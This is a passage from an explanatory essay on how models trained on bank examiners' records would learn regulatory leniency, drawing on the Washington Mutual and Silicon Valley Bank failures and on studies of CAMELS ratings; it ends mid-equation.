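Suppose an archive holds 200 examination files on identical banks. State teams led 100 of the examinations and downgraded 20 banks, while federal teams led the other 100 and downgraded 40. A model trained on these files can treat the two standards in several ways.

| Chance of a downgrade | State-led file | Federal-led file |
|---|---|---|
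| Examiners' record | 20% | 40% |
| Model that is not told which agency led | 30% | 30% |
| Model that is told which agency led | 20% | 40% |
| The same model, told "federal" for every file | 40% | 40% |

The model trained on the pooled files learns a mixture of state and federal standards. This would end the problem Tomy describes, where what happens to a bank can depend on which examiner it gets. But nobody chose the model's 30% downgrade rate as the right standard. If federal teams had led 150 of the 200 examinations, and each agency's downgrade rate had stayed the same, the model would predict 35% only because the agencies had divided the work differently.

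In real archives, the mix of state and federal ratings also varies with the bank's condition. According to Correia and colleagues, state agencies led 46% of examinations at banks eligible for rotation, but only about 13% at banks within a year of failure. A model trained on the pooled ratings would therefore learn a nearly even mix of the two standards for sound banks and something close to the federal standard for failing ones.

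A model that takes the examining agency as an input learns both standards, but someone has to choose which one it applies to a new file. Setting the input to the agency due to examine the bank next would preserve the difference between them. Setting it to "federal" everywhere would apply the stricter standard to all banks. That may be right, but it is a policy decision that can't be derived from the ratings.

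The agency input can also pick up differences between the agencies' banks, as well as differences in strictness. Across all US banks and thrifts, Agarwal and colleagues found that Federal Reserve ratings were 0.188 points harsher than state ratings after adjusting for the banks' financial figures. When they compared each bank with itself and adjusted for the date, the gap fell to 0.103. For the OCC, an apparent gap of 0.130 disappeared, although the second estimate was very imprecise. Much of the gap in the first comparison probably reflected differences between the agencies' banks. A model trained on all the files could make the same mistake and treat "federal" as a sign of a weaker bank. Training it only on banks in the rotation, and comparing each bank with itself, reduces this risk.

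Changing the input to "federal" leaves some of the state examiners' leniency in the data, because examiners also influence the financial figures. In the 2008 experiment, the strictly supervised banks reported capital lower than the others' by about 0.3% of assets, even though they paid out less in dividends, which should have left them with more. This is probably because milder examiners had let the other banks overstate what their loans were worth. A model given the label "federal" would therefore apply the stricter standard to a state-examined bank's overstated capital.

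Local economic data can also bring back the leniency. If the inputs include unemployment, the model can learn that state examiners are more lenient in a downturn and recommend the same in the next one. Removing unemployment may not help if other inputs, such as local house prices, carry much of the same information.

### Leniency that both agencies share

Rotation measures only the difference between the state and federal examiners' standards. If *s* is again the share of downgrades that the correct standard calls for, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the state and federal examiners' biases towards leniency, then, ignoring chance, state examiners downgrade *s* − *b*₁ and federal examiners *s* − *b*₂. Subtracting the first from the second cancels *s* and leaves *b*₁ − *b*₂.

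In the example, state examiners make 20 downgrades per 100 files and federal examiners make 40. That difference is the same whatever number the rules call for. If the right number is 60, federal examiners are also lenient and spare 20 banks that they should downgrade. If it is 30, state examiners make 10 too few downgrades and federal examiners make 10 too many. Comparing the two groups would not reveal leniency written into a rule they share. Two teams applying the Bank Board's goodwill rule in 1985 would both have counted goodwill as capital and passed the same insolvent thrift.

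Rotation also excludes the largest banks. Responding to the charge that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, CSBS cited the minutes of a November 2008 FDIC board meeting about a rescue of Citigroup. Citigroup had a liquidity rating of 3 even though the OCC was close to having to shut the group's national banks for lack of funds. The head of the OCC explained that the 3 was essentially the rating Citigroup would have after the rescue, which the board had yet to approve. The FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, replied that the FDIC did not rate other banks' liquidity that way. State examiners did not take turns examining Citigroup's national banks, so the rotation data contain no second rating to compare with that 3.

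## Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank: problems written down but not enforced

At banks too large for the rotation, examiners' written comments can provide a check on their ratings. For years before Washington Mutual (WaMu) failed in 2008 and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in 2023, examiners' written criticism was harsher than the ratings they gave. A model trained on the criticism will learn a different standard than one trained on the ratings.

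### Washington Mutual's satisfactory ratings

Washington Mutual (WaMu) was a Seattle thrift with more than $300 billion in assets, the largest firm the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw. In 2005 its managers decided to move from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans. Its main product let borrowers pay less each month than the interest they owed and added the shortfall to their debt. WaMu accepted the borrower's stated income without proof on almost three-quarters of these loans.

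OTS examiners made 545 findings about Washington Mutual's safety between 2003 and 2008, according to *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a joint review by the Treasury and FDIC inspectors general. Many concerned underwriting, the work of checking whether borrowers can repay.

| Examination | Findings | Examiners' view of home-loan underwriting | Overall CAMELS rating |
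|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 148 | Less than satisfactory | 2 |
| 2004 | 116 | Less than satisfactory | 2 |
| 2005 | 64 | Still less than satisfactory | 2 |
| 2006 | 45 | Better for prime loans, less than satisfactory for subprime | 2 |
| 2007 | 68 | Better for prime loans, less than satisfactory for subprime | 2 |
| 2008 | 104 | Risk not managed effectively | 3 from 27 February, 4 from 18 September |

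Some of the component scores improved over this period. OTS raised WaMu's liquidity score from 2 to 1, the best available, in the report it sent on 18 September 2007. It closed the bank a year and a week later, after depositors had withdrawn a net $16.7 billion in eight days.

The examiners told the reviewers that it would have been hard to lower the score for asset quality while WaMu was making money and borrowers were paying. But under OTS's own guidance, profits and low recent losses were not enough if a thrift was taking a lot of credit risk. Its handbook also defined a 3 for asset quality as "less than satisfactory", the phrase examiners kept using about the underwriting, so the 2 was forbearance by the agency's own standard. An OTS employee gave the same reason as the examiners in a September 2005 email, writing that OTS could hardly justify "much more than constantly nagging" because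 WaMu had not suffered much in losses. The email appears in the exhibit list of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010).

OTS never took formal action over WaMu's lending. Its formal order of October 2007 concerned controls against money laundering. A shortage of examiners does not explain this leniency, since OTS spent about 31,500 staff hours on the examination that began in January 2007, compared with 17,800 in 2003.

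In 2008 OTS asked WaMu for two informal agreements. WaMu's regulatory relations officer drafted the first, a board resolution. Two OTS regional managers objected that it required no specific repairs, but the regional director approved it. OTS sent WaMu the second agreement on 1 August. When WaMu objected to a requirement that a consultant review the board's oversight, OTS dropped it. OTS signed the agreement on 7 September, 18 days before the bank failed.

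OTS also relied on WaMu's database to track which faults the bank had fixed. The Treasury and FDIC OIGs reviewed eight status reports from the database and found examiners' sign-offs on only three. They also asked OTS about 39 serious criticisms that still appeared to be open. OTS produced evidence that 16 were closed, half of it handwritten notes on WaMu's reports. Another 16 dated from 2008 and were unresolved when the bank failed. For the other seven, OTS had no evidence or said that newer findings had replaced them. An engineer who used the database to learn which repairs satisfied the regulator would often be relying on WaMu's account of them.

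WaMu's fees made up 12% to 15% of OTS's budget, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The subcommittee found that OTS treated banks as constituents and blocked the FDIC's access to WaMu's data. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the relationship as regulatory capture.

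Capture is probably not the whole explanation, because the FDIC did not depend on WaMu's fees and was also slow to react. The FDIC rated banks' risk to the insurance fund on its own scale, from A (low) to E (serious). It moved WaMu from B to between B and C in mid-2004, then left it there for three years. FDIC examiners said they had not raised the alarm because the loans were performing. Once the mortgage market turned, the FDIC moved faster, rating WaMu D in early 2008 and E by the middle of the year, while OTS held its own rating at 3 until a week before the closure.

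The lenient rating also affected the FDIC's records. Insurance premiums depended on the OTS rating and on capital, so WaMu stayed in the lowest-risk premium category until the end of 2007. A model trained on those categories would learn OTS's leniency from another agency's data. Prompt corrective action did not help either, because WaMu counted as well capitalised until the day it closed.

### Silicon Valley Bank's late downgrade

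SVB served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so customers had reason to withdraw their money quickly. They took out more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

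The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work that April. It found that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The ratings of the bank and its parent company were slow to reflect these problems.

| Subject | What supervisors told SVB | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Risk management "not effective" (May 2022) | Satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, deficient in August 2022 |
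| Liquidity | Practices below expectations (November 2021) | Strong in May 2021, satisfactory in August 2022 |
| Interest-rate risk | Advice or spoken remarks in three examinations, then a first formal finding (November 2022) | Satisfactory, with a downgrade unfinished at the failure |

One case of leniency did not depend on what rating SVB deserved. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and supervisors accepted the shortfall as merely "operational". According to the review, the shortfall broke a Federal Reserve regulation, and supervisors should have demanded that SVB fix it immediately. Supervisors started drafting an informal agreement on SVB's wider weaknesses, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed more than seven months later.

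The review gives several reasons for the delays but says the root cause is hard to establish. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had the authority to change SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required this. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. The review found no evidence of unethical behaviour.

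Past ratings also made downgrades harder. When SVB outgrew its first supervisory team, the new team inherited the view that it was sound. In November 2021 the team found basic faults in how SVB managed liquidity, but questioned whether it was reasonable to change a rating only a few months old. A model that takes the previous rating as an input could learn the same bias against downgrades, since last year's rating usually predicts this year's well.

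### Learning from the text or from the action

Suppose an engineer trains two models on WaMu's examinations from 2003 to 2007, one to write examiners' comments from the loan files and the other to predict the bank's overall rating. The first would learn to call the underwriting less than satisfactory, and the second would learn to give the bank a 2.

A third model might predict the rating from the comments. It would learn that "less than satisfactory" goes with a 2, and so to discount the examiners' words. A language model trained on complete reports could learn both habits and write pages of criticism followed by a good rating.

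Examiners' written findings are not necessarily better training data than their ratings. Criticizing a bank is easier for an examiner than downgrading it, and the examiner may write more criticism if nothing is likely to follow. The Regulatory Review cites more than 500 "serious deficiencies" at WaMu, but OTS placed only 67 of the 545 findings in its most serious class. It classed 380 as recommendations, which also required correction, and 96 as observations, which did not. A model trained to treat every finding as grounds for a downgrade would be stricter than the examiners intended.

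### The mismatch as a test

The gap between words and action can still help to detect forbearance. Readers who cannot see the rating could score each report's text from 1 to 5, using the agency's published definitions. The gap is then

*G* = *A* − *T*,

where *T* is the score for the text and *A* is the rating the agency gave. A negative *G* means that the rating was milder than the words. WaMu's asset quality in 2005 would probably score a 3 on its text against a rating of 2, so *G* would be −1. The same method works for enforcement if the readers also judge what action the agency's policy called for.

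The measured gap between ratings and report text depends on who scores the text. In an invented example, 100 reports describe underwriting as less than satisfactory, and the agency gave 80 of those banks a 2 and the other 20 a 3. Readers who follow the definitions score every report as a 3, so the average gap is −0.8. If a language model trained on the agency's past ratings scores the text instead, it will give these reports an average of 2.2, because it has learned the agency's leniency. The average gap is then zero, and the leniency goes undetected.

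A gap can also have an innocent explanation. For example, strong capital may justify an overall rating of 2 despite weak underwriting. Some action takes time, too. Supervisors criticised SVB's liquidity management in November 2021 and lowered its liquidity rating the following August. A test would flag that delay if it allowed six months for action, but not if it allowed a year.

An analyst can partly correct for this by comparing the average gap at the banks that pay the highest fees with the average gap at other banks. If examiners exaggerate equally at all banks, the comparison cancels out the exaggeration, but it also cancels out any leniency that all banks receive.

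A more serious weakness is that the test can miss leniency when the examiners' writing is also mild. In May 2006 a WaMu employee emailed that the bank had got OTS "to see the light" and reduce an underwriting finding to a recommendation. Such pressure narrows the gap between written findings and enforcement. A thoroughly captured agency might show no gap at all, because its examiners would have stopped writing down what their superiors did not want to enforce. At SVB, supervisors put their early concerns about interest rates into advice and spoken remarks, so a test based on formal findings would have shown only a small gap on one of the risks that brought the bank down.

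Counting repeated findings is a simpler check that doesn't require scoring language. Between 2003 and 2006, 18% of OTS's most serious criticisms of WaMu were repeats, and its overall rating stayed at 2. But WaMu stopped marking repeats in its database in 2006, so this check also depends on who keeps the records.

### A higher bar for criticism

All these tests assume that the agency's standard stays the same. The Federal Reserve has since changed its own. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo to staff dated 29 October and published in November, Aiken and Williams (2025) told examiners to concentrate on a bank's material financial risks and not to devote excessive attention to processes and documentation that posed no material risk. They also told staff not to assume that past practices should continue.

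*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that memo in April 2026 and set thresholds for findings and enforcement actions. To issue a finding on safety grounds, supervisors must now conclude that a fault has significantly harmed the bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left alone. Enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires "abnormal" harm or an abnormal probability of it, where abnormal means substantially more than significant. Supervisors need enough evidence to make their estimates plausible, and the vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions.

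The revised principles also give more weight to banks' own work. If a bank finds a serious problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, examiners will normally record a non-binding observation instead of a finding. If the bank's internal auditors have confirmed a fix and their work is satisfactory, examiners should accept their conclusion without repeating the check. Examiners should then close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, and issue a new finding if it doesn't. For banks in the rotation, Federal Reserve examiners should rely as far as possible on the state's work in alternate years, so federal files could reflect more of the state examiners' milder standard.

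The management score may no longer count for more than the other components in a bank's overall rating. In May 2026, the federal and state agencies also proposed revising the CAMELS definitions to focus on material financial risk.

The records have begun to change. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), supervisors had 1,007 open findings at community banks at the end of 2025, 154 at regional banks and 457 at large institutions, including foreign ones. The numbers fell during 2025, mostly before the first memo could have had much effect. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing every open safety finding, and it has closed or downgraded some that did not meet the new standard.

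The share of large institutions that count as "well managed" has also risen, to about 80% from about 60% in 2025 and less than 40% in 2024, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. Part of the latest rise comes from a new definition that took effect in January 2026. Large institutions get separate ratings for capital, liquidity and governance, and they can now keep the status with one mildly deficient rating, whereas previously any deficient rating was enough to lose it.

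SVB's parent company had that combination in August 2022, with satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity and the milder of the two deficient grades for governance. On those ratings, it would have counted as well managed under the new definition seven months before it failed.

Formal enforcement began to decline well before any of this. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?*, published in July 2026, counts public enforcement actions from 2015 to 2025. It finds that the yearly average after the Covid pandemic was nearly 50% lower than before it at the Federal Reserve, 25% lower at the FDIC, and 4% higher at the OCC. The number of US banks fell by about 30% over the whole period, which could explain the FDIC's decline. It explains much less of the Federal Reserve's, because the number of banks that agency supervises fell by only 16%.

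The decline continued under regulators appointed by presidents of both parties, so the new principles cannot have caused most of it. The counts also can't show whether banks broke fewer rules or supervisors tolerated more violations. Brookings doubts that the Federal Reserve's banks became so much better behaved than similar banks under the FDIC.

### The dispute over the new standard

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, pointed in February 2025 to an "odd mismatch" between banks' finances and their ratings. From 2021 to 2024, fewer than half of the large institutions counted as well managed, although capital and liquidity in the banking system stayed above the legal minimums. Bowman argued that examiners' subjective views of governance, rather than measurable financial risks, might be driving the ratings. A bank that doesn't count as well managed may be unable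 to merge or open branches.

SVB's file gives this argument some support. The draft agreement that took seven months covered the board, risk management, information technology, liquidity, outside suppliers and internal audit. It did not name interest-rate risk, which supervisors had never examined thoroughly. A shorter list of financial dangers, more firmly enforced, might have done more good than 31 findings. Under the revised memo, a loss is significant if it would leave a bank less than well capitalised at either book or market values. Testing at market values is a way to detect the kind of loss that the old thrifts' accounts concealed.

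Critics can draw the opposite lesson from both banks. Poor management often comes before financial losses, sometimes years before. OTS examiners were criticising WaMu's underwriting in 2003, but the bank did not report a quarterly loss until the end of 2007. An examiner in 2005 would have struggled to show a significant probability of significant harm while borrowers were paying. The Federal Reserve's own review attributed part of the delay at SVB to pressure to gather more evidence, and the new principles make a similar demand written policy.

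Relying on banks' own checks also has a precedent at WaMu, where internal auditors had reported some of the same weaknesses as the examiners. The bank kept promising to fix them and replacing the managers responsible, then asked OTS to give the new managers time. Under the 2026 principles, an examiner might have had to treat some of those weaknesses as observations. Supporters could reply that the exemption applies only if the bank fixes the problem promptly and reasonably, which WaMu did not do.

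Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, cast the only vote against the new definition of "well managed". In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop the higher bar for criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator warned that the higher bar could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

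Before the dispute began, the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) had already recommended a compromise in which supervisors of large banks consider both forward-looking risks and financial indicators. That would not settle how much weight each deserves. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. He expects supervision to fail under the current light-touch approach, but finds that it also fails under officials who want it to be strong. Attempts to systematise examiners' work can both make supervision less effective and burden banks with needless demands. If he is right, an engineer cannot get a sound training set just by choosing the years when one party's appointees were in charge.

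### Old files under a new standard

The direction of the bias in the old records depends on this dispute. If 100 hypothetical institutions each had a mildly deficient rating for governance and satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity, none would count as well managed under the definition in force in 2024, but all of them could under the 2026 definition.

If Bowman is right, a model trained on the 2024 labels learns to be too strict and would wrongly hold back all 100. In the earlier formula, *b*, the lean towards leniency, would be negative. If the critics are right, the 2024 labels are sound and a model trained on the 2026 labels learns to be too lenient. As with the state and federal ratings, pooling files from the two years would only blend the standards, and someone would still have to choose between them if each file's date were added.

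Later losses could provide evidence, but at WaMu, as with the thrifts of the 1980s, an early check would have made leniency look justified. Models fitted to many banks' ratings can help show whether examiners are generally more lenient in good times.

The 2026 review also complicates the use of older files. Supervisors closed some findings because the bank had fixed the fault and others because the fault no longer met the standard for a finding. If the database keeps only the current status, both appear as "closed", and a model may learn to treat an unrepaired fault as a repaired one. The engineer needs each finding's original wording and class, and the date and reason it was closed.

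The mismatch test will need the same details. As examiners move lesser criticisms into observations and base ratings more on financial condition, formal findings and ratings should agree more often, so the measured gap would shrink whether supervision had become more accurate or more lenient.

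## Models fitted to bank examiners' ratings

The files of two failed banks cannot show how examiners usually turn a bank's condition into a rating. Economists have studied this by fitting statistical models to thousands of ratings in the Federal Reserve's confidential records. Although they wanted to understand examiners rather than replace them, they started the way imitation learning does, by looking for the formula that best reproduces the recorded decisions. Their results are the closest thing yet to a test of what a model would learn from real supervisory files.

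### Predicting a rating from a bank's accounts

Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, used 13,020 examinations that 2,272 lead examiners carried out between 1998 and early 2020. (Two of the four researchers had earlier compared state and federal ratings.) They kept to banks in the regular rotation, where the bank's condition should have no bearing on which examiner it gets. They also left out special examinations of troubled banks, so only 11% of the ratings are a 3 or worse. Their basic equation was

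*R* = *βX* + *γ* + *ε*,

where *R* is the overall CAMELS rating and *X* is a set of figures from the bank's latest quarterly report, such as its capital, profits and overdue loans. The weights *β* are those that best fit the recorded ratings, *γ* is a constant for each state in each quarter, and *ε* is the part of the rating that the formula cannot explain. The bank's previous rating is not an input.

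The researchers call *ε* discretion and measure it in two ways. Directional discretion is the average of *ε* over an examiner's ratings, so a positive number means the examiner is tougher than most. Absolute discretion is the average size of *ε*, ignoring its sign. An examiner who rates one bank half a grade above the formula and the next half a grade below has directional discretion of zero and absolute discretion of 0.5.

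The standard deviation of directional discretion across examiners was 0.135 of a grade, after a correction for the small number of examinations per examiner (about six on average). In a simulation, variation of this size gave a bank that would otherwise be rated 2 a 4.2% chance of being rated 3 or worse. In the records, 6.7% of banks rated 2 were rated 3 at the next examination, so differences between examiners could account for more than half of those downgrades. The spread was about as wide among federal examiners alone, and among state examiners alone, as in the whole sample.

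These measures compare examiners only with their colleagues. If every examiner in Florida had rated banks too leniently in early 2009, the constant *γ* for Florida in that quarter would have absorbed the leniency, and all of them could have shown a discretion of zero. An agency using the formula to rate new banks would also have to supply a *γ* for the new quarter, which means choosing how strict to be. If it used the average of past values, its ratings would be as lenient as past ratings were on average.

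Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how examiners combine the six component scores into the overall rating. Management got 49% of the weight, followed by assets with 15%, capital with 12% and earnings with 11%. After the 2008 crisis, the weight on management rose to 56%. A bank's accounts explain the management score much less well than the scores for assets or earnings, and examiners often disagree about it. *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (2025) cites results from a later version of the study on banks that state and federal teams examined at the same time but reported on separately. The two teams gave different overall ratings in 28% of cases and different management scores in 31%. A model that uses only financial data therefore lacks much of what determines the rating.

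### Why bank failure is an imperfect yardstick

Researchers need a reference standard to find out whether examiners or a formula rate banks better. Bank failure is an imperfect standard because supervision affects which banks fail. Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of a harsher rating by comparing similar banks that happened to get tougher or milder examiners. A rating one grade worse raised a bank's main capital ratio by 1.79 percentage points within a year and cut its loan growth by 9.7 points. The bank's next rating was 0.6 of a grade better as a result.

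In an invented example, 200 equally weak banks each have a 20% chance of failing if left alone. Examiners rate 100 of them mildly, and 20 fail. They rate the other 100 harshly, which makes those banks raise capital, and only 10 fail. Someone who judged the ratings by failures would count 90 of the harsh ratings as false alarms. A model trained to predict failure, with the rating as an input, would learn that a harsh rating is a sign of safety.

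The regulator also helps decide when a bank fails, because it orders the closure. Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision in the 2008 crisis made banks close sooner, which would make strict ratings look more accurate than mild ones in any test that counts only failures within a short period. Delaying closure has the opposite effect, and such a test would count the insolvent thrifts that stayed open in the early 1980s as survivors.

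Tomy also warns that examiners may give a bank a 5 only once it will obviously fail, perhaps to protect their own reputations. Predicting failure a year ahead is also an easy test, since a well-known score based on company accounts predicts bankruptcy that far ahead with 95% accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues instead looked at loans made before the examination. They measured how the share of overdue and non-performing loans changed between the quarter before the rating and the quarter after. A rating can make a bank more careful about new loans, but it cannot easily change whether existing borrowers pay. Almost all banks stay open after an examination, so the researchers could observe this outcome whatever the rating. This avoids the selective-labels problem in studies of bail or parole, where nobody knows what people kept in custody would have done if released.

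Examiners can still affect the figures by making a bank admit that a loan has gone bad, and a harsh rating would then seem to have predicted losses that the examiner had made the bank report. This does not seem to explain the results, because banks that were assigned habitually tough examiners reported no larger rise in bad loans than the others. A more serious limitation is that the test covers only loans and only one quarter. It would not have detected the risk that brought down SVB, whose losses were on securities.

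### Examiners against formulas

By this test, examiners' discretion was useful on average. When a rating was worse than the formula predicted, the bank's existing loans tended to deteriorate in the following quarter. But the examiners who departed most from the formula were no better at predicting problems than the rest.

The researchers then compared the actual ratings with the formula's predictions from the banks' accounts, and with a new weighted average of the examiners' six component scores that cut the weight on management from about half to 29%. They later revised the paper and added machine-learning models (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, *Weighted Noise*, 2024).

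| Model | Fitted to | Compared with examiners' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Formula using the bank's accounts | Ratings from the same examination | Worse at predicting loan problems and the next rating |
| Reweighted component scores | Ratings from the next examination | Slightly better on loan problems, worse on the next rating |
| Machine-learning models in the revised paper | Specific outcomes to be forecast | Better at those narrow tasks, but did not reproduce the ratings |

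Both of the original alternatives thus imitated examiners. The researchers used loan performance to test them but not to fit them. Any leniency that examiners share from one year to the next would remain in both models. The second model's disadvantage in predicting the next rating may not mean much, because the next examiner sees the previous rating and may stay close to it.

The reweighted formula predicted loan problems slightly better across thousands of banks, but it would have removed the one warning in SVB's overall rating. According to Agarwal and colleagues, SVB had an overall rating of 3 before it failed because examiners gave it a 3 for management and put great weight on that score. Its other component scores were all 2. The formula puts a 29% weight on management, so SVB's average would have been 2.29, which rounds to 2.

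### Last year's rating as an input

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studies the companies that own banks rather than the banks themselves. The Federal Reserve alone supervises these holding companies. Until 2019 it rated all of them on a single scale, which runs from 1 to 5 like CAMELS, but the largest have since moved to a different system. The data cover 25,245 examinations of 2,593 companies from 2005 to 2023.

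Their benchmark predicts each rating from the company's finances, its share price if it has one, and its previous rating. It explains 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. In the simplest version, which has six inputs, a one-grade increase in the previous rating raises the predicted rating by 0.684 of a grade.

The large weight is reasonable because a weak company usually stays weak for a while, and the old rating reflects what the last examiner learned on site. But the formula cannot separate that knowledge from leniency. If the last examiner gave a 2 to a company that deserved a 3, the error lowers the next prediction by 0.684 of a grade.

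Suppose an agency adopted the formula's output as the official rating and used it as the previous rating in the following year's calculation. The company in this example deserves a 3 every year, and the formula would predict exactly 3 if the previous rating had been right.

| Years since the lenient rating | Rating if the agency keeps decimals | Rating if the agency rounds each year |
|---|---|---|
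| 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.68 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.78 | 2 |

The old leniency would fade over several years if the ratings kept their decimals. But supervisors issue these ratings as whole numbers, so 2.32 rounds down to 2, and the next year starts from the same place. The leniency then persists until new bad news raises the prediction to 2.5. For that to happen under the formula's weights, the company's annual profit would have to fall by nearly 0.6% of its assets, which is roughly the entire profit of an average company in the sample.

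The same input also hides lasting leniency from researchers. If every year examiners give a weak company a 2, the benchmark predicts a rating close to 2. The gap between the actual and predicted ratings is then small or zero, even though every rating was too lenient.

Leaving out a bank's previous rating, as Agarwal and colleagues did, prevents past leniency toward that bank from directly affecting its next predicted rating. But the formula's weights are still fitted to lenient ratings, and the prediction loses whatever the last examiner discovered.

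### Leniency over the cycle

Beyhaghi and colleagues applied the same formula to all 19 years, with no separate constant for each period, so changes in examiners' average strictness remain visible. During the 2008 financial crisis, ratings were on average 0.280 of a grade milder than predicted. By 2014, after Congress had tightened the law, they were 0.080 harsher. The difference of 0.36 is equivalent to 36 of every 100 companies with the same figures getting a rating one grade worse in 2014 than in the crisis. Ratings were mild again in the years before SVB failed.

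The researchers describe this as leniency in good times and strictness after bad ones, but the ratings were most lenient during the crisis itself. In the 2024 study, the average bank rating worsened sharply before the crisis and was at its worst in 2009. Examiners were therefore downgrading banks, but apparently by less than the banks' losses implied.

Some of that gap may reflect delay rather than tolerance. The formula responds as soon as a loss appears in the accounts, while examiners may need another visit before they change a rating. The same figures can also mean different things at different times, since a loss in a general slump may reveal less about a bank's managers than the same loss in a boom. In *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*, Buch (2025), who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, gives the example of government support during the Covid pandemic,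 which reduced the economic damage in a way that a rule fitted to earlier years would not account for.

Beyhaghi and colleagues acknowledged the problem and tested whether their results were stable over time. They found that an examiner's distance from the company had much the same effect on the size of the deviations in every period. This supports their result about distance, but it does not establish that a given level of capital or profit should earn the same rating in 2009 as in 2014.

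Even if the swing is real, the figures do not show which year had the right standard. Zero on this scale is roughly the average strictness from 2005 to 2023. If examiners were too lenient throughout that period, those in 2014 may only have been the least lenient.

The choice of training years therefore matters as much as the choice of model. A model trained on all 19 years would apply roughly the average standard of the period, which is stricter than examiners were in the crisis and more lenient than they were in 2014. A model retrained each year on the agency's latest ratings would lag slightly behind the cycle, applying the leniency of a crisis during the recovery and the leniency of a boom during the next downturn.

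### Noise or private information?

The two studies disagree most about the part of the ratings that their formulas cannot explain. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise noise, although they find that the unexplained part helps to predict loan problems. Beyhaghi and colleagues emphasise private information that examiners gather, but they also find that some examiners are persistently tougher than others.

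The main evidence that differences between examiners' ratings are noise comes from the rotation of examiners among banks. Over many examinations, each examiner in a state should see the same mix of hidden strengths and weaknesses, so private information cannot explain why some are always tougher. Agarwal and colleagues also found that examiners who had just given one bank a bad rating were more likely to give the next bank a bad one, although the two banks' conditions were generally unrelated.

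Examiners' deviations from the benchmark may reflect information that was not in the public data, because the deviations were larger when examiners had more chance to learn such information. Examiners deviated more when they visited in person, when their office was close by and when the company had no publicly traded shares. An on-site visit added 0.027 of a grade to an average deviation of 0.219, and a distance of more than 50 miles subtracted 0.033.

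Closeness could also make examiners more sympathetic, and one cannot tell from the size of a deviation whether the examiner had learned something or had been won over. Beyhaghi and colleagues separately found, however, that ratings were slightly harsher after on-site visits and at nearby companies, which is not what one would expect if closeness led to favours. But the agency may have chosen to visit companies that already worried it.

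Distance, the type of visit, the year and the company's finances together explain only about 4% of the variation in the size of the deviations in examiners' ratings. Beyhaghi and colleagues also report that companies with unexpectedly harsh ratings had 5.9% fewer assets a year later, and that the effect hardly changed after they adjusted for each examiner's usual toughness. This shows that ratings have consequences, but not that the harsh ratings were correct, because a mistaken downgrade could also make a company shrink.

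Private information explains their result for mild ratings less well. If an examiner gives a better rating than the accounts suggest because of good news that outsiders cannot see, the company should go on to have fewer non-performing loans. Instead, after a rating one grade milder than predicted, non-performing loans rose by 0.1% of assets, compared with an average level of 1.3%. Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest that leniency let risks build up.

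Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the benchmarks. Beyhaghi and colleagues include the previous rating in theirs, so the part of a rating it leaves unexplained is mostly what changed since the last examination. In the 2024 study, the unexplained part also includes anything examiners have known for years but that never appears in the accounts.

Repullo argues that noise and private information cannot be fully separated, because what an examiner learns from talking to managers is an uncertain signal. Repullo also sees only weak statistical evidence that high-discretion examiners add nothing but noise. Tomy, discussing the 2026 study, notes that the unexplained part also includes measurement error and the effects of any financial data missing from the formula.

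Using a model to smooth out differences between examiners can remove either errors or useful information. Suppose 100 banks have identical accounts, and examiners give 80 of them a 2 and 20 of them a 3. A model fitted to these ratings predicts 2.2 for every bank, which rounds to 2. If all 100 banks deserved a 2, the model has corrected 20 arbitrary downgrades. But if examiners gave the 3s because they had found hidden problems, the model has removed all 20 warnings.

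### When a model beats the people it imitates

A model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality test results to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgments. Most of the formulas matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to, though usually by a small margin. Robyn Dawes later showed that even a formula that gives every factor equal weight can outperform experts.

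The explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. They get tired or distracted, or are still thinking about the last case. A fitted formula keeps the rule and drops the lapses. The framework that Agarwal and colleagues use for bank ratings, slightly rearranged, shows how far this advantage extends. Let

*R* = *R*\* − *b* + *e*,

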